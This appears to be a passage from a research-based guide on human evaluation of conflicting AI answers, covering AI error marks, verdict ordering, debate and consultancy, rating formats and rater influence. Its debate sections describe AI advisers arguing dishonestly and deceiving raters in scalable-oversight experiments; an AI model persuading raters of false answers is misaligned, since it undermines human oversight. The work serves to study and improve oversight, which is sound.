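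Researchers who evaluate machine translation have tried to save time by having an AI mark suspected errors before the rater starts. The rater then removes false marks and adds missing ones. In the rice example, the AI would highlight "so the rice is safe" in Model A's answer as a possible mistake.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, added AI error marks to the method from *Error Span Annotation* (2024), in which raters mark each error as minor or major and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. GPT-4 placed the first marks, but the score was left entirely to people. The raters were professional translators judging translations from English into German.

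The AI's marks reduced the average time per passage from 58 to 52 seconds, about 10%. The paper emphasises a larger saving, from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error. But that figure makes the process look faster than it was, because passages ended up with more than three times as many marks when the AI had placed some in advance (an average of 1.63 instead of 0.45). The 10% saving is the relevant figure for someone who needs a verdict on each passage.

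Agreement rose more clearly, with the correlation between two raters' scores for the same passage increasing from 0.376 without AI marks to 0.533 with them. Raters who repeated the task after two months also agreed better with their earlier scores. However, people who start from the same marks may agree because the marks influence them in the same way. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7 with AI marks, perhaps because highlighting errors drew attention to faults. Without reference labels for the scores, the researchers couldn't tell whether the lower ones were more accurate.

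Zouhar and colleagues checked whether raters with AI marks still read the unmarked text by corrupting parts of some translations and leaving those parts unmarked. In one, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with the words "squirrels are never". Raters with AI marks flagged the corrupted part 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. But they scored the corrupted translation below the original 76% of the time, compared with 86% for raters without marks. These results are mixed, but they don't suggest that raters were blindly following the AI.

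Reviewers may also accept false error marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) added false errors to the marks made by earlier human raters, then asked professional translators to review them. The translators left 12.8% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones, although the researchers had expected almost none. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8% of the false errors.

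Riley and colleagues also tested marks from AI systems. Reviewing these took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Human raters had found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems, so the reviewers still had to search for the rest. The AI marks improved quality by one measure, because raters who started with them agreed better with a reference that people had reviewed twice. That reference is only a substitute for the correct answer, but it was made without AI marks, so a bias towards the AI shared by the raters and the reference can't explain the improvement.

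Newer models have not removed the need for this review. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, and found that they still struggled to mark errors in the right places. People also had difficulty, especially with detailed error categories and less widely used languages.

AI error marks can also favour particular models. Zouhar and colleagues found that the process with GPT-4 marks ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did GPT-4's marks on their own. They warn that such marks may be biased towards systems built on the same model. When two AI models disagree, neither should mark the other's errors, and the designer should avoid using a checker from the same family as either model.

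All the raters in these two experiments were professionals, and crowd workers may be easier to sway. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, online participants over-relied on AI more than tutors did when shown its label, with or without highlighted passages. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance, so it may sway raters less than a verdict does, as long as someone checks that the right passages are highlighted.

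### What to reveal first

These findings suggest that the screen should show the evidence, then ask for the rater's first verdict, and only then reveal any AI verdict. None of the experiments tested that whole sequence on conflicting AI answers. Jain and colleagues placed the AI's help above the sentence from the start and asked for one verdict, so their results cannot show whether a different order would have reduced over-reliance.

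The best evidence for putting the AI's conclusions later comes from product reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Sometimes the summary was positive and the reviews negative, or the reverse.

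AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Raters' own reports are therefore a poor guide to whether an AI verdict influenced them.

Putting the summary last reduces its influence, but that improves accuracy only when the summary is misleading. The study measured opinions of products, with no correct answer, so it can't show which order leads to better verdicts. The first source anchored people's judgements, so showing a one-sided selection of quotations first could do the same. A designer can reduce this risk by looking for evidence on both options and choosing the quotations before the AI reaches a verdict.

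Asking raters for a first verdict makes them think before they can copy the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step reduced over-reliance. The first verdict also gives the designer a record of what raters concluded without seeing the AI's. If a rater sees the AI's verdict from the start and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether the rater would have reached the same conclusion alone.

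The drawback is that people may defend their first verdict even when it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) asked people for an answer and their confidence in it, then showed them an AI's prediction, followed by an explanation. In the 206 cases, from 27 people, where the first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. A rater with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

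This held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confident people resisted the AI for reasons other than being right more often. The analysis was exploratory and included no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer caused the resistance. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points to another possible cause, which is concern about how one appears to others. Its participants also answered first and could revise only when the AI disagreed, and some kept worse answers of their own. That experiment also didn't vary whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer.

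For the rice question, the screen could first show the two options with the Food Standards Agency's warning about toxins and any evidence that supports Model A. The rater would choose an option, see the AI checker's verdict and have one chance to revise. The designer should save the rater's first and final choices and, where reference labels exist, count how many revisions correct an error and how many introduce one. If more revisions introduce errors than correct them, the designer should remove the checker's verdict from the screen.

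## Showing the case for each side

A designer can show raters an argument for each answer and ask which argument is stronger, instead of showing them one AI checker's verdict. Much of the research on this method comes from *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own.

In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, usually over several rounds, and then the rater decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this for AI systems in 2018, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the rater can often ask questions. Researchers usually assign the answer so that the adviser is right half the time. In *paired one-sided arguments*, the rater sees a case for each answer, but neither side replies to the other.

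Suppose a consultant argues that the leftover rice is safe because reheating kills the bacteria. A rater who doesn't know that the bacteria can leave a toxin behind has no reason to ask about it. With paired arguments, the rater also reads that a toxin can remain, but may not notice that killing the bacteria doesn't remove it. In a debate, the adviser for Model B can point this out, and the rater can see whether the other side has an answer. But the other side might invent one, for example by claiming that the toxin is harmless in small amounts.

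### When the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested paired arguments on 192 people. Each person answered four hard two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they made a first guess, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Before the discussion, half of them read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5 was right on three of each person's four.

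People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. Their final answers were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them. People who saw the arguments did not improve significantly more than those who didn't, and neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

On the questions the model got wrong, people who read the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers did not plan this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests. Each person had one such question, and across both groups 72 of the 192 answers were right. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the discussion, so some of these people may simply have agreed with it.

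The arguments seem to have made people less willing to follow the model. On average, the odds people gave the model's answer rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Because the model was usually right, the extra doubt was often misplaced. The group with arguments had a worse Brier score, 0.376 compared with 0.329, which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth.

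A large gain on the cases a model gets wrong can be hard to see in the average. In this invented example, the model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and the table shows how many the raters answer correctly.

| What raters see | Model right (75 questions) | Model wrong (25 questions) | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Arguments, with no loss where the model is right | 63 | 12 | 75 |
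| Arguments, with some loss where the model is right | 58 | 12 | 70 |

Accuracy on the model's mistakes rises from 28% to 48%, but this adds only five percentage points to the average because the mistakes are a quarter of the questions. Five extra errors on the other 75 questions cancel that gain. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same 20-point gain would add only two points to the average, and a drop of just over two points in accuracy on the remaining questions would cancel it.

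Recchia and colleagues found no loss on the questions the model got right, so their result looks more like the second row than the third, with a gain too small to detect in the average. They note that Kenton and colleagues found such a loss in a 2024 study that used AI models as judges.

### Research that confirms a wrong answer

The second study in the same paper gave 106 freelancers more time and access to the web. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, revised their probability, and gave a final one after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually right. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

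The list did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what they already believe. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, quotes participants' explanations for trusting wrong answers. Several had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as support. One leaned towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct."

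That reasoning makes some sense when the AI is right three times out of four. But people are wrong to treat finding no problems as strong new evidence that an answer is correct, especially in a field where they wouldn't recognise a problem. Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches but no AI help, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered anyone's accuracy, but GPT-4 clearly didn't help much here.

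An argument for the other option might have given participants something specific to look up. The second study did not include one, so it shows a problem that presenting both sides could address, but it does not test whether doing so helps.

### Experiments on debate

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used arguments written by people. The researchers gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations chosen to support each option, and some saw both of these plus an argument for each option. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve it further. The researchers suspected this was because the writers did not respond to each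 other's arguments.

In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected raters up to five minutes per judgement. Raters were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not significant.

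Debate did better when raters could not read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), only the advisers could see the story, and they could quote from it. With human advisers, raters were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. With AI advisers, debate had no advantage (78% compared with 80% for consultancy). The AI debaters used quotations less than half as often as people did, and 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

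*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used hidden stories, with language models as advisers, and this time debate helped. Human raters were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most errors in debates happened because the adviser for the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The quality of quotations therefore seems to matter a great deal, which is consistent with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues and the DeepMind experiment on AI help, where quotations were beneficial.

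More recent experiments have tested people on subjects they already hold beliefs about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Raters could question the advisers, which were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, over three rounds. Raters' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

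The difference was much larger for people with mainstream views. Their final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, and the difference was not significant. Mainstream raters changed a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. A single persuasive adviser who was wrong about a detail could therefore mislead people whose view of the subject was generally correct.

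In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text. Accuracy rose significantly after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

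These figures may overstate the benefit of debate. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who abandoned a wrong belief and simply guessed would also have improved. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. By a rough calculation, if the two formats worked equally well, groups of that size would still finish nine or more percentage points apart about one time in four.

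When the researchers combined several raters' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting raters discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. In a pooled sample, raters who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all raters. A designer could therefore send the less confident verdicts to more raters.

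AI judges reacted differently from people. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. Designers therefore can't rely on tests with AI judges to find out whether arguments help people.

### Why the results differ

The table shows raters' final accuracy when they saw both sides and when they saw the alternative.

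| Experiment | Alternative | Both sides | Alternative's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Discussion with a model that is right 75% of the time | 73% | 69% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | Adviser right half the time | 84% | 74% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Adviser right half the time | 88% | 78% |
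| Rahman and colleagues | Adviser right half the time | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Adviser right half the time | 57.6% | 48.8% |

All the gains of about ten points come from comparisons with an adviser who is wrong half the time. This is a weak baseline, because anyone who always trusts that adviser will be right only half the time.

The results of Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this matters. Their raters ended with the right answer in about 84% of consultancies where the adviser was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If raters responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, consultancy would be as accurate as debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. At 75%, the rate in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, consultancy would be about two percentage points more accurate. Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments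 may therefore come from the alternative each one compared with debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) objects to comparing debate and consultancy by accuracy. It proposes measuring how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth. If a rater believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage of truth is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. This measure is sensible for a developer who wants to train honest advisers, but someone who only needs correct labels still has to know how often the raters are right.

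Consultancy, in which the adviser is right half the time, is less artificial when two models disagree. If they contradict each other on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right. When the models are equally reliable, each is right in half of these cases, even if both are right 95% of the time overall. A rater who hears from only one of them is then in much the same position as a rater in consultancy. When the models are not equally reliable, as with GPT-6 and the cheaper judge JEV, following the more reliable one may work better than any debate.

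It also matters whether raters know which answer the model favours. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had read both arguments could ask GPT-3.5 for its own answer, and they knew that the model was usually right. In most of the debate experiments, copies of one model argued for both sides, so raters had no favourite to follow. Recchia and colleagues warn that even a guess about what the model believes can bias raters, which is another reason to hide the models' names.

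When raters can't see the source, they can learn what it contains only from the advisers' quotations, so debate can help by letting each adviser reveal what the other left out. Arguments have less to add when raters can search the story themselves, as in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. Debate can still help, though, since Carro and colleagues found an improvement without hidden text.

The length of the exchange is a weaker explanation. The successful experiments with COVID-19 claims and new technologies used three rounds, while the arguments that Recchia and colleagues tested had only one. But these experiments also differed in their questions, advisers and raters. In the two-round experiment, the same raters gave judgements before and after seeing the counter-arguments, and the extra round made almost no difference.

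### Which disputes suit arguments

The best reason to show both sides is that raters can't ask about a problem they have never heard of. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, raters' most common error in consultancy was failing to get the key evidence out of the adviser. An opponent can raise that evidence without being asked, which also gives raters who trust the AI too much a specific reason to doubt it.

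The objection is that a skilled writer can make a weak answer look as well supported as a strong one. Two arguments of equal length can mislead readers in the same way as a summary with false balance. Researchers graded a sample of the arguments from the two-round experiment on a scale of 1 to 10. Arguments for the right answer scored higher, but those for the wrong answer still averaged above 7. Raters in that experiment were more often confidently wrong after reading arguments, unless the scoring gave them a strong reason to abstain when unsure. In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters two opposed AI outputs also failed to improve their accuracy.

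No experiment here compared different kinds of dispute, so deciding which format suits which kind is a matter of judgement. The objection is strongest for simple facts that a reliable source can settle. For the rice question, the Food Standards Agency's warning is quicker to read than a debate, and nobody has to defend dangerous advice. Arguments are more useful when the verdict depends on whether one point answers another, as in a legal question or a long proof. They also suit subjects on which raters start with firm beliefs.

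Giving both sides equal space is less misleading in disputes over values, where both may have good reasons. The designer should still match the arguments in length and style, or the verdict may depend on which is better written. Showing arguments is a poor choice when the models have made different assumptions about the question, because a debate would make two correct answers seem to conflict.

A designer who shows arguments should allow each side at least one reply and require quotations that the rater can open and check. The designer should also let the advisers concede points. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to defend their assigned position throughout, which suits an experiment but could mislead a rater who needs the right answer. In the rice example, Model A's adviser could explain that reheating kills the bacteria, then concede that it has found no evidence that reheating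 removes the toxin.

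## Choosing the form of the rater's answer

Raters can only choose from the answers the interface offers. One rater may think that Model B is right about the toxin but too blunt, while another may have no idea which model is right. If the only options are "A" and "B", the designer can't distinguish either of them from a rater who is certain. Other formats record more, but they take more effort and still leave something out.

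| Format | What it records | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer the rater picks | The least effort | Doubt, ties, strength of preference, and cases where both answers are wrong |
| Choice with "tie" or "cannot tell" | Also whether the rater has a verdict | A clear rule for using the extra option | Strength, reasons, and whether tied answers are both good or both bad |
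| Graded preference | Which answer is better and by how much | A decision about what counts as "much better" | Whether the better answer is any good |
| Separate scores | The quality of each answer | Two judgements per pair | Small differences between answers with the same score |
| Response set | Every option the rater finds reasonable | A judgement on every option | Which reasonable option the rater would pick |
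| Choice plus highlighted text or a reason | The passage or cause behind the verdict | More time for the rater, and analysis afterwards | Anything the rater noticed but did not mark |

### What a majority vote discards

A click on one of two buttons carries at most one bit of information. If a share *p* of raters choose A, the average information in one click is:

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

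A choice between two buttons gives one bit of information when raters split evenly. When they split 95 to 5 it gives only 0.29 bits, because anyone could have guessed most of their choices in advance. Adding options raises the maximum to 1.58 bits for three buttons, 3 bits for an eight-point scale and 4.64 bits for two separate scores from 1 to 5. These are only upper limits on the useful information, since someone who clicks at random on an eight-point scale also produces three bits, all unrelated to the models' answers.

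Combining the clicks into a single majority label loses more information. The label is "A" whether 100 raters favour A by 52 to 48 or by 95 to 5. A second group of raters could easily reverse the first result but almost certainly not the second.

Models trained on such labels can inherit the false certainty. *Diverging Preferences* tested this on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a reward model on one combined label per response. When raters agreed on the better response, the model predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two. When raters were split, with strong preferences on both sides, the predicted gap was still 1.34. Standard reward models trained on every rater's label also failed to tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. The researchers had more success with models that predict a range of scores for each response.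 That kind of training is impossible if a designer stores only "A", so it is worth keeping every rater's answer.

### When several answers are reasonable

A vote can split because raters disagree with one another or because individual raters find two verdicts reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case *rating indeterminacy*, which arises when an item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define what to judge. Forced choice makes the rater pick one option and doesn't record how they chose it. To collect a response set, the designer replaces "Select ONE option that best applies" with "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply".

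In this invented example, a model tells a user that rice left in the cooker overnight is fine to eat, and 100 raters judge whether the advice is safe. The user didn't say whether the cooker was on its keep-warm setting.

| What raters find reasonable | Number of raters | What they pick in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only "safe" | 45 | 45 "safe" |
| Only "unsafe" | 30 | 30 "unsafe" |
| Both | 25 | 20 "safe", 5 "unsafe" |

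In a forced choice, 65 raters choose "safe" and 35 choose "unsafe". In response sets, 70 raters mark "safe" and 55 mark "unsafe". If the developer wants to block any advice that at least half of raters could reasonably call unsafe, they would block this advice based on the response sets but allow it based on the forced choices.

A split of 65 "safe" and 35 "unsafe" doesn't determine the raters' response sets, because 65 raters who accept only "safe" and 35 who accept only "unsafe" would give the same result as a group in which some raters accept both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered only when the instructions tell raters which option to pick if several fit. For a yes-or-no question, the designer can add "Maybe" and define it as "both answers are reasonable". It should be a separate option from "cannot tell", which a rater might pick for lack of knowledge.

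The loss matters when a developer uses human verdicts to choose an automatic judge. Suppose Judge X calls the rice advice "safe" in both formats, while Judge Y picks "unsafe" when forced to choose but marks both options when allowed. Judge X looks better because it matches the human majority, but Judge Y's response set leads to the same blocking decision as the human raters' response set.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals among eight AI judges on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to block were 30% less consistent with people's. That was among the worst cases, but on some tasks both methods picked the same judge.

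The researchers simulated the human response sets in this study because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed a rate at which people who had picked one option would also have accepted the other, and varied it across the range they had measured in AI judges, which on one task ran from 0.10 to 0.53. In the rice example, the rate is 20 out of 65, or 0.31. When the rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. That measure compares the full split of human votes with the judge's, which is another reason to keep the vote counts. How much harm forced choice does with real people remains unknown.

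Response sets may also take raters more effort. One way to reduce that effort is to collect both response sets and single choices for a small sample, then use the pairs to estimate how people turn response sets into single choices. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings were enough for this to work almost as well as collecting full response sets.

### The same people in two formats

Many developers prefer comparisons to separate scores because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person judged their items twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format they scored single responses from 1 to 5. In the other they saw two responses, picked A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much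 better. Two people judged each of the 720 pairs.

Graded preferences were no more reliable than separate scores. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily, was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for graded preferences. When the researchers reduced both to A, B or neither, agreement was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for preferences.

The formats still produced different labels. The preference implied by a rater's scores for two responses matched the same rater's direct choice between them only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in about 12% of cases the rater favoured one response when scoring and the other when comparing. The items that raters strongly disagreed about also differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

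Some of this would have happened even if the format hadn't changed. Nobody did the same task twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency. Strong disagreement also meant different things on the two scales. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume scores and comparisons are interchangeable. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the labels from both formats, overall agreement hardly changed, and the disputed items still had no clear label.

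### Why preferences diverge

A bare choice also doesn't show what raters disagreed about. *Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets with different answer formats. Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four raters per pair gave graded preferences and could declare a tie, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which used separate scores. The datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so the format may not explain the gap.

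The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
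| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, while errors played a part in at most a quarter of disputed pairs. In most of the other pairs, a majority vote would record a difference in taste or interpretation as a difference in quality. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately on them (kappa about 0.6).

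For a factual conflict, asking which answer is correct, instead of which is better, at least tells raters to ignore the length.

### Asking for a reason

Designers can also ask raters why they chose an answer, but the reasons need checking separately from the verdicts. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied AI answers to maths problems in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5, serving as an AI inspector, and native speakers both judged the same 179 answers. They agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct (kappa 0.932). For the 142 answers that the native speakers had judged wrong, agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.093) on whether the model that gave the answer had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

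A second group of native speakers judged the same 142 answers and agreed fairly well with the first group (kappa 0.659 on the 121 answers where both gave a definite verdict), which suggests that the reason was clear enough for people to judge. Beesetty then gave the AI inspector the exact instructions that the people had received, and its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the answers it could decide. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the instructions. The original prompt used a broader definition and gave no example, and the inspector had to look for several kinds of failure at once. People and AI judges need the same definition of each reason before their answers are compared.

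All the human raters saw the same example, which may have made their interpretations more alike. The study also covers only one kind of failure in school-level maths, so other reasons could be harder to agree on.

Tick boxes are safer than a drop-down menu that allows only one reason, because a rater using the menu might stop at the first reason that fits. In Beesetty's larger collection, half of the failures showed evidence of more than one kind of mistake, and a program gave each failure the first label that fitted. The share labelled as a dropped detail ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order in which the program tried the labels.

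A comment field also helps, because raters can use it to report problems that a menu of reasoning mistakes wouldn't include, such as a faulty question. In one problem, the Chinese and Bengali translations left out the fact that certain puppies had spots. The models solved the problem as written, but their answers didn't match the reference label. One reviewer commented that the question never mentioned the spots.

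Raters may not use an option to abstain. The first group never chose "Not sure" in 179 judgements, while the second chose "Unclear" 21 times in 142. Beesetty couldn't tell whether the people or the instructions caused the difference. Raters who never abstain may still be unsure of their answers.

### Highlighting the text

Raters can also mark the passages that led to their verdict. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people compared two long answers to a difficult question about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

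The full task took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. The extra 36 seconds seem very short for about ten highlights and 40 ticked reasons. Raters may have decided faster at the end because they had marked the problems as they read. The texts were also long, and reading them took most of the time in either format. Highlighting would probably add a much larger percentage to the time needed to choose between short texts.

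Raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47), but hardly at all on exactly which passages to highlight. Nobody had to mark every fault, so a missing highlight is poor evidence that a passage is sound or that the rater rejected someone else's highlight. If one rater in five highlights the sentence about the toxin, the other four may have accepted the sentence, overlooked it or thought its fault too obvious to mark.

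CH-Wang and colleagues used the highlights to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The model first rewrote its own answer one disliked passage at a time. Each step produced a training pair in which the edited version was marked as preferred. An answer with four disliked passages gave four pairs, each showing the effect of one change. An ordinary comparison of two answers gives only one pair, and the answers in it differ in many ways.

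Four people then compared answers from the resulting models. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, the untrained model scored 1383, the model trained on plain choices 1465 and the one trained on stepwise edits 1634. The 169-point gap between the two trained models implies that people would prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time, but the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be very small. Most of the gain didn't depend on having more pairs, since a model trained on a random selection of the edits, matched in number to the other methods, scored 1620.

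These results support the procedure as a whole but don't show how much the highlights contributed. The model trained on plain choices didn't learn from any rewritten answers, and the researchers didn't test rewrites based on an AI's own criticism. The rewrites don't directly benefit someone who needs to label a disagreement but isn't training a model. For that person, the highlights are useful mainly for checking whether raters noticed the decisive difference.

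### Influencing raters to fit a model

Designers can also keep the buttons the same and change how raters decide which to press. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared short sections of two routes.

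An algorithm that learns from such choices has to assume a *preference model*, a rule for how people choose. Under the *partial return* model, people compare the points each section earns. Their choices follow the formula used for DxHF's simulated raters, with points in place of helpfulness scores and *β* set to 1.

Under the *regret* model, people compare how far each section falls short of the best possible play. Suppose section 1 makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, while section 2 makes three moves towards the goal. Section 1 earns −2 points and section 2 earns −3, so the partial return model predicts that 73% of people will choose section 1. But section 1 leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than section 2 does. If driving straight to the goal is the best play, section 1 falls five points short of it and section 2 matches it, so the regret model predicts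 that 99% will choose section 2. An algorithm that assumes the wrong model will misinterpret these choices.

The researchers tried three ways to make people's choices fit a model:

- **Information shown.** About 40 people per group saw each section's points, its regret or neither figure. Nobody told them to use the figures, but both kinds significantly shifted choices towards the matching model.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the figures or received no such training. Both kinds of training worked within the same game. When people moved to a new game, only the training on partial return still had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.
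- **Question wording.** Groups of nine saw "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes had a small but significant effect in the intended direction. The one about decisions did not.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third preference model, but the question significantly shifted choices towards the regret model.

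In most of the experiments, algorithms learned the game's true scoring better from the influenced choices. One exception was training people on partial return, which made their choices fit the model better, but the algorithms learned the scoring less well from them.

### Measuring a preference or manufacturing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change only how people express their underlying values. On this view, the methods improve measurement, much as clear instructions improve a survey. The results support this, because the methods led to learned scoring rules that were more accurate when checked against the true scoring, which the researchers knew.

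The objection is that the participants were applying the researchers' values. The researchers had taught them the points for coins and moves, so the experiments couldn't show whether people's own values would stay the same. A person can also honestly give different answers to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" If a dataset records the first answer as a preference, it contains a preference that nobody expressed. And when raters have been trained to follow a model, a good fit between their choices and the model is poor evidence that people naturally choose that way.

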